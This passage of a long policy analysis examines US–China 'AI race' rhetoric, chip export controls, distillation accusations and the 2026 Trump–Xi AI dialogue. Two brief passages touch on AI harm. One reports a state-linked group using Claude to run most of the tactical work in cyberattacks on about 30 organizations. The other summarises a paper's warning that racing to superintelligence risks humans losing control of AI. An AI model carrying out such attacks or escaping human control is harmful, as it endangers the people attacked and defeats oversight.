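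Abiri's main example of the Regulation Sacrifice is the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress was debating at the time of the June 2025 hearing. Supporters tied deregulation to the AI arms race more directly here than in any other case, warning that America would lose without the ban. The House had passed the ban in May as part of a huge budget bill, so the vote is a poor guide to what members thought of the ban itself. The argument failed in the Senate, which removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

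The claim that the frame blocks regulation is also too broad. Chip controls are a form of regulation, and their supporters invoke the race as heavily as their opponents do. In its comments on the Action Plan, Anthropic praised American "dominance" and asked for fewer obstacles to using AI, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system". The companies and officials Abiri quotes used the race mostly to oppose domestic rules on American developers.

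Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, where regulators softened their chatbot rules in 2023, but concedes that the evidence there is more circumstantial because Beijing makes policy in private. Singer and Sheehan had attributed the same change to the need to catch up, but also to the need to revive the economy, which has little to do with a race.

### The case for American leadership

The competition may still be real, and some people who use the frame have serious reasons for wanting America to lead. Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for communications policy now at CSIS, told Roll Call that leading in AI was "essential to our strategic national interests". He said that China uses data to monitor its citizens and networks to suppress dissent, so a country that buys American technology is more likely to get systems built on American ideas about privacy and the role of government.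 Lang also acknowledged a "tension" between keeping technology from China and making China depend on it.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security and a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, made the case in more detail in testimony in December 2025. He divided the competition into three parts: building the most powerful models, getting other countries to use them, and adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces. He said the United States might "sprint ahead" in the first and still "lose the marathon" if its companies and government were slow to use what they had.

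Chhabra argued that the United States led in the most advanced models mainly because it had better chips. He said the best American designs were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies made probably about a hundred times as many of them. China was ahead in electricity and manufacturing and had a large supply of its own researchers. He quoted Xi's call at the April Politburo session to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and core technologies as proof that Beijing knew where it was behind. He wanted America to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", Jake Sullivan's phrase from 2022.

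He had an obvious commercial interest, because chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But Anthropic also gave up some business in September 2025, when it stopped selling model access to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chhabra believed that no other leading American developer had done so. A company that used the race only as a sales pitch would have had little reason to turn customers away, though the decision also supported Anthropic's case for making its rivals do the same.

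Chhabra's most concrete example of the danger is better evidence for controlling who can use powerful models, which he also recommended, than for the value of being ahead. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations around the world. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. This shows that AI already matters to national security, as Chhabra said. But the attackers were using an American model, so America's lead did not protect the victims.

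He mainly asked the administration to keep advanced chips out of China, including Nvidia's H200, which is less powerful than its newest chips. Munis reported that by the Hill and Valley Forum in March 2026, Nvidia had approval from both governments to sell advanced AI chips in China. Anthropic and Nvidia had each told Washington that their policy would help America win, so the wish to win cannot by itself explain why the administration chose Nvidia's policy.

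## How the language shifted around the Trump–Xi summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and each meeting brought an announcement about AI cooperation. American officials kept saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Chinese state media objected to this language, although several people they published or quoted described much the same contest.

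### Copying, and DeepSeek V4

In the months before the first meeting, American companies and officials often talked about theft. On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to improve their own models, a practice known as distillation, according to Fudan CGAIG's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). A House committee had made a similar charge against DeepSeek in 2025. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a package of export control bills, including the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing entities based in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The State Department also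 told its diplomats worldwide to raise the matter with other governments.

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April, the day after the memo. The largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which made it the largest model that anyone could download. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens (pieces of words), well below the price of similar American models.

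In the essay, researchers at an AI governance institute at Fudan University in Shanghai called the timing "strategic" and a "vivid illustration" of global competition. A company cannot prepare a model in a day, so the memo is unlikely to explain the date. Their stronger argument was that distillation can help a model imitate another's answers but cannot transfer the design of the network or the methods that make it cheap to run. They credited DeepSeek with important innovations in both.

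The Fudan writers saw the accusation as a way to preserve a story in which Chinese AI depends on American achievements and the United States keeps "an irreplaceable lead". It does serve that purpose, because a rival that cheated has not really caught up, but it could also be true. The writers did not deny that Chinese laboratories use distillation. They called it an established practice and accused Americans of a double standard, since the American coding tool Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The comparison is weak, because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 openly, while Anthropic was complaining about fraudulent accounts.

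### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so in nine years. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) contrasted the friendly occasion with the Kratsios memo and new sanctions on Chinese companies. Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, which would be the first under Trump. Biden's officials had held such talks in Geneva two years earlier.

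The two governments described the summit differently. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared their official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Liu wrote that Washington "came away advertising deals" and Beijing "came away advertising a doctrine". The doctrine was a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Cold War diplomats and strategists used "strategic stability" for a nuclear balance in which neither side could gain by striking first. Trump and Xi applied it to the whole relationship, but it is still a phrase for managing a rivalry.

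Specialists in both countries thought the new dialogue mattered. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* said that building institutions to deal with "mutual vulnerabilities" was one of the summit's less noticed achievements. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan, presented the summit as a step towards a more pragmatic approach to AI, though its title kept the word "competition".

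### Chinese objections to the race, June to August

In June a People's Daily commentary called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. It warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" and against dividing AI into rival spheres of influence, according to *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. The commentary accused "some people" in the United States of having a "zero-sum mentality" and of weaponising AI through export controls and restrictions on investment and cloud computing.

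The commentator argued against a cold war but used an image from the Cold War, so readers were still left with the idea of two camps, one of them at fault. The commentator also accepted that competition and cooperation would coexist in AI. By contrast, China's July 2025 plan for global AI governance, which was addressed to every country, did not use the word "competition".

On 25 June People's Daily Online (2026) published a longer and angrier English-language article on what it called the "China AI Threat" narrative. Its main example was Build American AI, an American organization that had hired a marketing firm to run an influencer campaign praising American AI and portraying Chinese AI as a danger. The American journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed the campaign in May. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University said such campaigns were meant to bring about tougher sanctions and protect American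 firms' market share. American critics of the race frame have made the same argument about the companies that fund its promotion.

People's Daily Online interviewed four experts at Chinese universities and research institutes, some more combative than others. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, said Washington was stirring up anti-China feeling to justify containment. Chen Qi of Tsinghua University called competition between the two countries "understandable", given their different political systems, and suggested the two sides start by working together in areas that were not sensitive.

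The article also said that China held more AI patents than any other country and that its core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. The State Council's 2017 target was 1 trillion yuan by 2030, so on this figure China reached it five years early, unless the definition of the industry has changed.

In July, Xi spoke in person at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, to which he had only sent a letter in 2018. The lines that Chinese media later repeated were about safety and poorer countries. He wanted to ensure that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability", and he asked for help for the Global South to prevent "new historical injustices". At the conference, China announced a World AI Cooperation Organization and promised 5,000 training places for developing countries.

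Chinese state media and commentators drew a more competitive conclusion from the same event, where China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in the "global AI race", according to Asia Times (2026). That phrase may be the reporter's, but the claim still treats the partnerships as gains against a rival, as the White House's 2025 Action Plan treated customers for American technology. American reporters used the race frame freely in their own voice that month. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) introduced the talks as a response to tensions between two countries that "compete for dominance in the AI race".

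### Kimi K3 and "Beyond the AI race"

Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model that summer, again for anyone to download. The most explicit account of the American reaction comes from Xiao Qian, a Chinese scholar and vice-dean at Tsinghua University. In *Beyond the AI race* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily on 10 August, Xiao wrote that K3 had intensified debate in Washington and renewed discussion of export controls, spending on AI infrastructure and alliances. Xiao did not name or quote any American, so the essay is better evidence of how the debate looked from Beijing than of what people in Washington said.

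Analysts at the American bank JPMorgan described K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, more calmly. They said both had "landed close to the US capability frontier" and were much cheaper to run. They thought the United States still led in capability and China was competing on cost, openness and distribution. By contrast, prominent Americans had spoken of a "Sputnik moment" within a week of R1's release in January 2025.

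Despite its title, Xiao's essay does not deny that there is a race. Xiao opens by saying that China is "no longer merely catching up", and calls the question of who is winning "important" but "increasingly incomplete". He then describes two "competing visions", AI as a strategic asset and AI as a global public good, and assigns the second to China. In this account, the two countries are still competing, but over whose idea of AI is better, and China comes out ahead. China Daily noted that the views were not necessarily its own.

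A week later the People's Daily made a similar case to readers at home. Its front page on 17 August ran two matching columns about AI side by side, laid out like a traditional Chinese couplet. The left column covered how AI policy benefits people in China, and the right one covered how China's AI helps the rest of the world. The China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies the Chinese press, translated the main passages. These passages mention safety, fairness and the Global South, but do not mention a rival.

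David Bandurski, the project's director, thought the page implied that China's political system was superior, since it credited a "new-type whole-nation system" (新型举国体制) with the results. Chinese officials also use that phrase for concentrating the country's resources on technologies such as advanced chips, so an informed reader could see it as a reference to competition. The front page is still the best of these texts for judging what the Party tells its own public, because Xiao's essay and the June article on the "China AI Threat" were both published in English for foreigners.

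### September: dominance, and who should slow down

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, made the bluntest Chinese statement of the year, though he holds no government post. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", he told a peace conference in Penang, Malaysia, in early September. He accused the United States of "weaponising and militarising AI" and suggested that China's control of rare earths could limit how far Washington turned AI into military power. This is close to the arms race frame, with rare earths as the source of leverage, as chips are in American speeches.

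ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reported Gao's remarks under a headline that continued "China warns US against technological dominance". Readers would have taken this for a government warning, but Gao does not speak for the Chinese government. The headline writer also supplied the phrase "arms race".

The Next Web reported that on 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Kratsios had used the same phrase in April, but the accusation now came from security agencies and named companies.

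Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated the charge that month in a long letter that also asked AI companies to slow down for safety. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Amodei also wanted stricter chip controls. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in the proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, replied that America would lose its competitive edge over China if it adopted a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they built, but thought it important to stay ahead in the race.

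The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper that belongs to the People's Daily, asked Chinese experts about this dispute and argued that both American camps wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. The Russian state outlet Sputnik republished the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, said officials wanted to defend American "hegemony" and companies were trying to put pressure on China by talking of slowing down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the companies' warnings "a face-saving excuse" for huge investments that had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

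Amodei's letter gave the experts' theory some support, since it combined a request for restraint with measures to hold back Chinese companies. But the theory is almost impossible to disprove, because if going faster and going slower are both ways to contain China, no American policy on the speed of AI could be evidence against it. Amodei also asked Anthropic's American competitors to slow down, which containment does not explain.

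Ma had a simpler explanation of why nobody would stop: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The remark is a clear statement of the race frame, although it appeared in a Global Times article against zero-sum thinking. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, was the only person in the article who spoke for the Chinese government. He said that "vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern AI and served no one's interests. He spoke more generally than the experts and, in his reported remarks, did not accuse the United States of anything.

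In American coverage, the race frame was also becoming an argument for talks. On 16 September, CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) described a "race for AI supremacy" in the reporter's own words and cited analysts who feared the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". Counting uses of the phrase would group this story with Johnson's remarks, although Johnson used the race as a reason to keep going and the analysts as a reason to cooperate.

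### One dialogue with two names

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails, and summarised his position as support for "unfettered development" that would keep America's edge. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control.

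The two governments agreed on regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for communicating about serious incidents. They announced this in nearly identical sentences, apart from the name of the technology. Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence", so the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

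*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". If so, the Chinese government did not keep to the agreement in its own English text. China may simply not have objected to the term, since it had little reason to adopt Trump's wording and the Americans had some reason to publicise it.

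Neither version of the agreement refers to a race or to competition. The race framing came from Berkowitz, who recalled Trump saying that the main thing that mattered in the AI race was beating China. The incident channel reminded some people of the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That comparison makes AI sound like a nuclear weapon, but it also recalls that two hostile governments found it useful to talk. Nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

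Chinese state media described the result more warmly. In Beijing Review, a state-run English-language magazine, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) reported that the two presidents wanted their countries to use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". The essay, by outside contributor Edemilson Paraná, calls the language of an "AI race" "not politically neutral" because Americans use it to argue for data centers, lighter regulation and the interests of their leading companies. It cites OpenAI's statement that this is a race the United States "can and must win".

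Paraná, like Xiao, considers the rivalry real. The essay says strategic competition is unlikely to soften because AI is too important, and it treats American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance as responses to each other. It therefore holds both countries partly responsible, unlike the June article in People's Daily Online. An editor in Beijing may have found this easier to print from a foreign contributor than from a Chinese official.

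### Guardrails in Shenzhen

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. In July 2025 the White House had cited the race as a reason to remove rules. Trump was now willing to accept some rules, but he cited the race as a reason to limit them.

Bessent announced on 11 November that the new dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Five days later the Commerce Department again tightened controls on advanced chips, this time including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers could use remotely. On 19 November Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two were friendly, and had hugged briefly when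 Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, but that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

The American statements about AI came from Trump's interview with NBC and Bessent's with CNBC the next day. China's account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Subject | Trump and Bessent | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi said AI must always remain "under human control" |
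| Safety | Both leaders wanted "minimum guardrails" | Xi asked for more coordination against safety risks |
| Military AI | Bessent called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia | Not mentioned |
| Competition in AI | American laboratories must keep their lead | Not mentioned |

The Americans described an agreement, while Xinhua described a request from Xi. China has wanted people to control AI weapons since at least its 2021 position paper, so it had no obvious reason to hide such an agreement. Xinhua may have left the agreement out of its short summary, or Bessent may have made general remarks sound firmer than they were.

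Bessent's wording also varied. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone choosing its own target would fall under the first wording but might not fall under the second. Trump was vaguer still about the guardrails, saying that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

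On the same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could hold the technology back. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) both led with the contrast between the two presidents. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Xi's request for coordination was as undefined as Trump's guardrails, and a country that is behind has more to gain from asking the country ahead to be careful.

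Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race. He said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were using in cyberattacks. But he said keeping humans in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Officials had spoken in much the same way throughout the autumn, using race language alongside talk of cooperation. Race language may still have made up a smaller share of what American officials said about AI than it did in 2025, but no published count covers 2026.

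Bessent also gave a reason to doubt David Sacks's argument that selling chips to China would keep it reliant on American technology. AsiaOne quoted him as saying there had been "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China could buy with a license, because Chinese companies were trying to develop their own. He thought those companies were "probably many years behind".

Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

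## Whether the frame describes a race or helps to cause one

By the end of 2026 the leaders of both countries were talking about guardrails while their governments still competed over chips and models. Whether that competition is a race is a separate question from whether years of calling it a race helped to cause it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and all withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the customers' response made a false rumour true. The same rumour could also start a run on a bank that was already insolvent, but it would then only hasten the bank's failure. Similarly, talk of an AI race could be false and do harm, or it could be true and either make matters worse or make no difference.

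### Who is racing, and towards what

Several critics of the race frame rely on "The Most Dangerous Fiction", an essay by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. In passages that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces, he writes that the story of America and China racing to dominate the world "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argues that "[a] race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that China has not been trying to win this one. He says the race to AGI that does exist is between companies, most of them American.

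The strong version of the race story assumes, among other things, that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI could reach such a point, but he disputes that China's government is trying to get there first.

He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, gave more evidence in an essay for The Wire China after the World AI Conference of July 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also wrote that the top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, though they expected ordinary rivalry between the two countries to continue.

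AI improved very quickly over the following year, so those advisers may have changed their minds. Official language has changed slightly. China's five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer, whereas the AI Plus program of 2025 did not mention AGI. But the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the phrase may mean something less ambitious than AGI. Transformer adds that Beijing has not brought the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

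Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks China is "running several different AI races". *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), his testimony to the House Select Committee in April 2026, names three: efficiency, adoption, and the use of AI in physical things such as robots. Chinese laboratories build models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and they store numbers less precisely to save computing power. They let people download many of their models free, and total downloads of Chinese models have passed those of American ones on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

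Two months later, on a Brookings podcast, Chan said that the idea of an AI race "flattens everything". But his evidence fits one version of the race quite well. The White House's Action Plan described a contest to get the world to use American technology, and by Chan's account Chinese companies are winning many of the customers who care about cost. Efficiency isn't really a separate goal either, because Chan says that Chinese laboratories pursue it "largely out of necessity", to keep pace with American laboratories that have far more chips. His evidence counts mainly against the race the USCC had in mind in 2024, which was to build AGI first.

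People who think the race is real can point to Chinese documents. The State Council set 2030 as the date for occupying the commanding heights of AI, and Xi told scientists in 2021 that countries were fighting over such heights. These statements show that China is competing, but they do not refute Ó hÉigeartaigh, because a government can want the world's leading AI industry without wanting to build AGI before anyone else.

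Chinese company founders are a harder problem for his argument. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and *The three main doctrines* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. If the real race to AGI is between companies, these companies are in it. The usual reply is that they are much smaller. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. By Chan's account, however, export controls and a shortage of capital both hold Chinese laboratories back. A company that cannot buy enough chips will spend less than its rivals however much it wants to win, so spending is a poor guide to these companies' aims.

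There are also signs of official interest. *The three main doctrines* mentions a 1 trillion yuan Bank of China program for AI and robotics, and reports that China warned its AI leaders against travelling to the United States, where officials might press them for secrets. Governments give that kind of advice to people they consider strategically important. Yet Chinese companies still publish their best models for anyone to download, which suggests that China does not treat them as a decisive weapon.

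R. David Edelman, the former Obama administration official, doubts that competition explains most American policy but thinks it explains more in China. On the Brookings podcast he called the race a "rationalization of policy" in the United States but "more baked into the dynamic in China", which is close to the reverse of Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. He offered no Chinese document or decision as evidence in that exchange. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks the competition is real and describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers.

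Much of this disagreement is about which race people mean. Mark Beall told Congress that there were two. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, objects to treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", a view Ferguson could also reject. China is competing for technology and customers, and some of its companies want AGI, but there is little public evidence that its government is racing to build AGI first.

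### How talk might cause a race

The claim that race talk feeds a race has four steps:

1. Americans say that the United States must win the AI race.
2. Chinese officials hear this and conclude that America means to dominate China or hold it back.
3. They speed up their own work, or restrict something America needs, such as rare earths.
4. Americans cite the response as proof that there was a race all along, and then speed up or add restrictions of their own.

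The cycle could equally start in Beijing.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of a race narrative from the risks of an actual race, and the claim depends on this difference. The dangers they considered included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. But they wrote that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. Ó hÉigeartaigh takes a stronger position in a later essay.

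*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precaution and cooperation less likely. It also says that an AI race "has long since established itself" in practice, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from talk of a race. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) discusses the American belief that the United States would build better values into AI than China would. It suggests, more cautiously, that the "mere existence of such views" could be a risk if it adds to the sense of an arms race.

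By 2026 critics were claiming with less hesitation that the frame helps to cause a race. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), which introduces Verity Harding's Cambridge anthology, says that the frame's power lies less in its accuracy than in "its ability to become self-fulfilling". Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction of a race dangerous for the same reason.

### What a provoked race would risk

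*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) describes three risks that would follow if arms race talk did cause a race to superintelligence. The first is that America might lose. The second is war. Nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, so two rivals could each believe themselves the stronger, and a government that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. The third and worst is that people might lose control of the machines, since a race leaves less time for safety research and makes the two countries less willing to share it.

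The best argument on the other side comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argues that only a country well ahead of its rivals has time to slow down and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack before America got there, and that an American government would use its lead to improve safety.

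They think that China is not yet racing to superintelligence but that the United States could "goad Beijing into a contest". Their case against race talk depends on this second claim, which is the least supported part of the paper. They cite only a 2024 essay in Palladium magazine for the statement that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. They also describe a cause that requires no race talk, the possibility that superintelligence would let one country take over the world. Chinese leaders who believed this was possible would have a reason to race even if no American politician had ever mentioned one.

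*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing*, the University of Chicago thesis of June 2026, states the causal claim most strongly. It calls describing AI competition as an arms race "a performative act that helps produce the competitive dynamics it seeks to explain". Philosophers call an utterance performative when saying it does what it describes, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. The term is a little too strong here, because a minister who announces an arms race creates one only if others react.

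The thesis also links three types of arms race to different outcomes.

| Type | What the rivals compete over | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | Chips, computing power, industry, talent, natural resources | The most likely of the three to lead towards war |
| Conventional | Military capabilities ready for use | Uncertain, from escalation to stalemate |
| Existential | The survival of the nation or regime | Can encourage cooperation |

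It finds all three in the AI competition, but mainly the latent type. If it is right about the outcomes, the most alarming talk, about survival, may do less harm than the everyday struggle over chips. This is hard to reconcile with the warning from Rendall and colleagues, who most fear a race in which each side thinks everything is at stake. Events in the autumn of 2026 give the thesis mild support. American analysts cited the danger of a race as a reason for talks, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents while still quarrelling about chips.

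### Testing the steps

Each side clearly pays attention to what the other says. By 2017, a Chinese defense engineer was writing that the Americans believed in an "intelligent" arms race, and Esper and the national security commission quoted Chinese plans as proof of a contest. These interpretations were not always accurate. Representative Krishnamoorthi, for example, made Xi's "battle for core technologies" sound like a battle against the United States.

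The best evidence that American words affect Chinese thinking is still a complaint that Samm Sacks of New America heard in Shanghai. A Chinese participant said the Action Plan's first line made things very hard for advocates of safety guardrails. American words had reached a Chinese policy debate and weakened one side, as the causal claim predicts.

The remark does not show that the advocates of guardrails lost. China's July 2025 plan for global AI governance called for AI to be safe and controllable, and in August AI Plus dropped the 2017 language about international competition. Officials had probably written most of both documents before they saw the American plan, so the documents are weak evidence that its language had no effect. The safety rules that China adopted from late 2025 would be a fairer test.

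There is much more evidence that China has sped up in response to the United States, but it was responding to policy rather than to talk of a race. Chan told the House committee that American actions pushed China's chip program "into high gear", referring to the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and on the most advanced chipmaking machines, and then to the export controls of October 2022 and 2023. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese-made chips had nearly 41 percent. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls.

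Even so, the American controls accelerated an effort China had already begun. In 2014 it set out to become a global leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes the controls and China's "escalatory response" as a snowball effect, which is the same cycle driven by actions instead of language.

American export controls appear to have contributed to Chinese behavior that Americans then cited as a reason for more controls. According to Chan, Chinese laboratories use distillation partly because they are short of computing power, and some of that shortage comes from American controls. In 2026 American officials accused the laboratories of stealing technology through distillation, and members of Congress who wanted tighter export controls repeated the accusation. The controls may not have been decisive, since distillation is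 cheap and Chinese companies might well have used it anyway.

Officials sometimes cite evidence of a race to justify a decision they have already made. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. R1 could not have caused the decision, since the Republican platform had promised the repeal the summer before. But David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that R1 "shows that the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind the order. The case fits well with Liu and Widder's account, in which claims and hardware reinforce each other.

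It is harder to show that race talk changes American policy than to show that it accompanies it. "There's an open secret in DC", Samm Sacks told Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." That is an exaggeration, since supporters of a ban on state AI laws invoked China and still lost by 99 votes to 1. Both parties believe that America should beat China in AI, so that belief cannot by itself explain why they disagree about regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China".

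American companies' spending is also a doubtful example of the frame causing a race. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes hundreds of billions of dollars in investment to the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the AGI race is mostly between American companies, they would be spending to beat each other whether or not anyone mentioned China, and the US–China frame explains less of their speed. The frame could still influence governments, which decide on permits, safety rules and exports.

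### Capabilities and interests as a common cause

The race language and the policies may come from the same facts. AI has become more useful to armies and economies, each government can see the other investing in it, and officials describe what they see. In that case, removing the word "race" from every speech would change little.

The order of some events fits this explanation. R1 came before the talk of a Sputnik moment. Chinese military writing about AI grew rapidly after the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy and AlphaGo's victory at Go, both of which gave officers reasons for concern other than rhetoric. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defense. They would presumably still want it if American senators softened their language.

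American race language and American chip policy have also moved separately.

| Date | American official language | American chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Military reasons; no "race" in the officials' press release | Much tighter |
| July 2025 | "A race to achieve global dominance" | Looser: sales of Nvidia's H20 resumed |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", while keeping the lead | Tighter, including chips in overseas data centers |

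Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) noted that Washington's security experts were unhappy that an administration that had promised "Winning the Race" in its plan had decided to sell H20 chips to China again. If race talk led directly to restrictions, the most emphatic talk should have come with the tightest controls. Defenders of the causal claim can answer that race talk leads to whatever policy the speaker expects to win with, and David Sacks expected to win by selling. But the claim would then fit both tighter and looser controls, so it would not predict much.

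The common-cause explanation also has gaps. R1's abilities cannot explain why, after its release, some Americans wanted stricter chip controls and others wanted fewer rules at home. China's capabilities alone cannot explain why Americans described its government as racing to AGI when there was so little public evidence that it was.

Domestic politics may fill some of these gaps. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, the war historian Lawrence Freedman shows in the Cambridge anthology how states can lock themselves into competitions driven as much by domestic pressure as by any real need abroad. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated foreign threats for their own gain. On this account, the companies and politicians who benefit produce both the talk and the policies, and China reacts to the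 policies.

### Data that could separate the explanations

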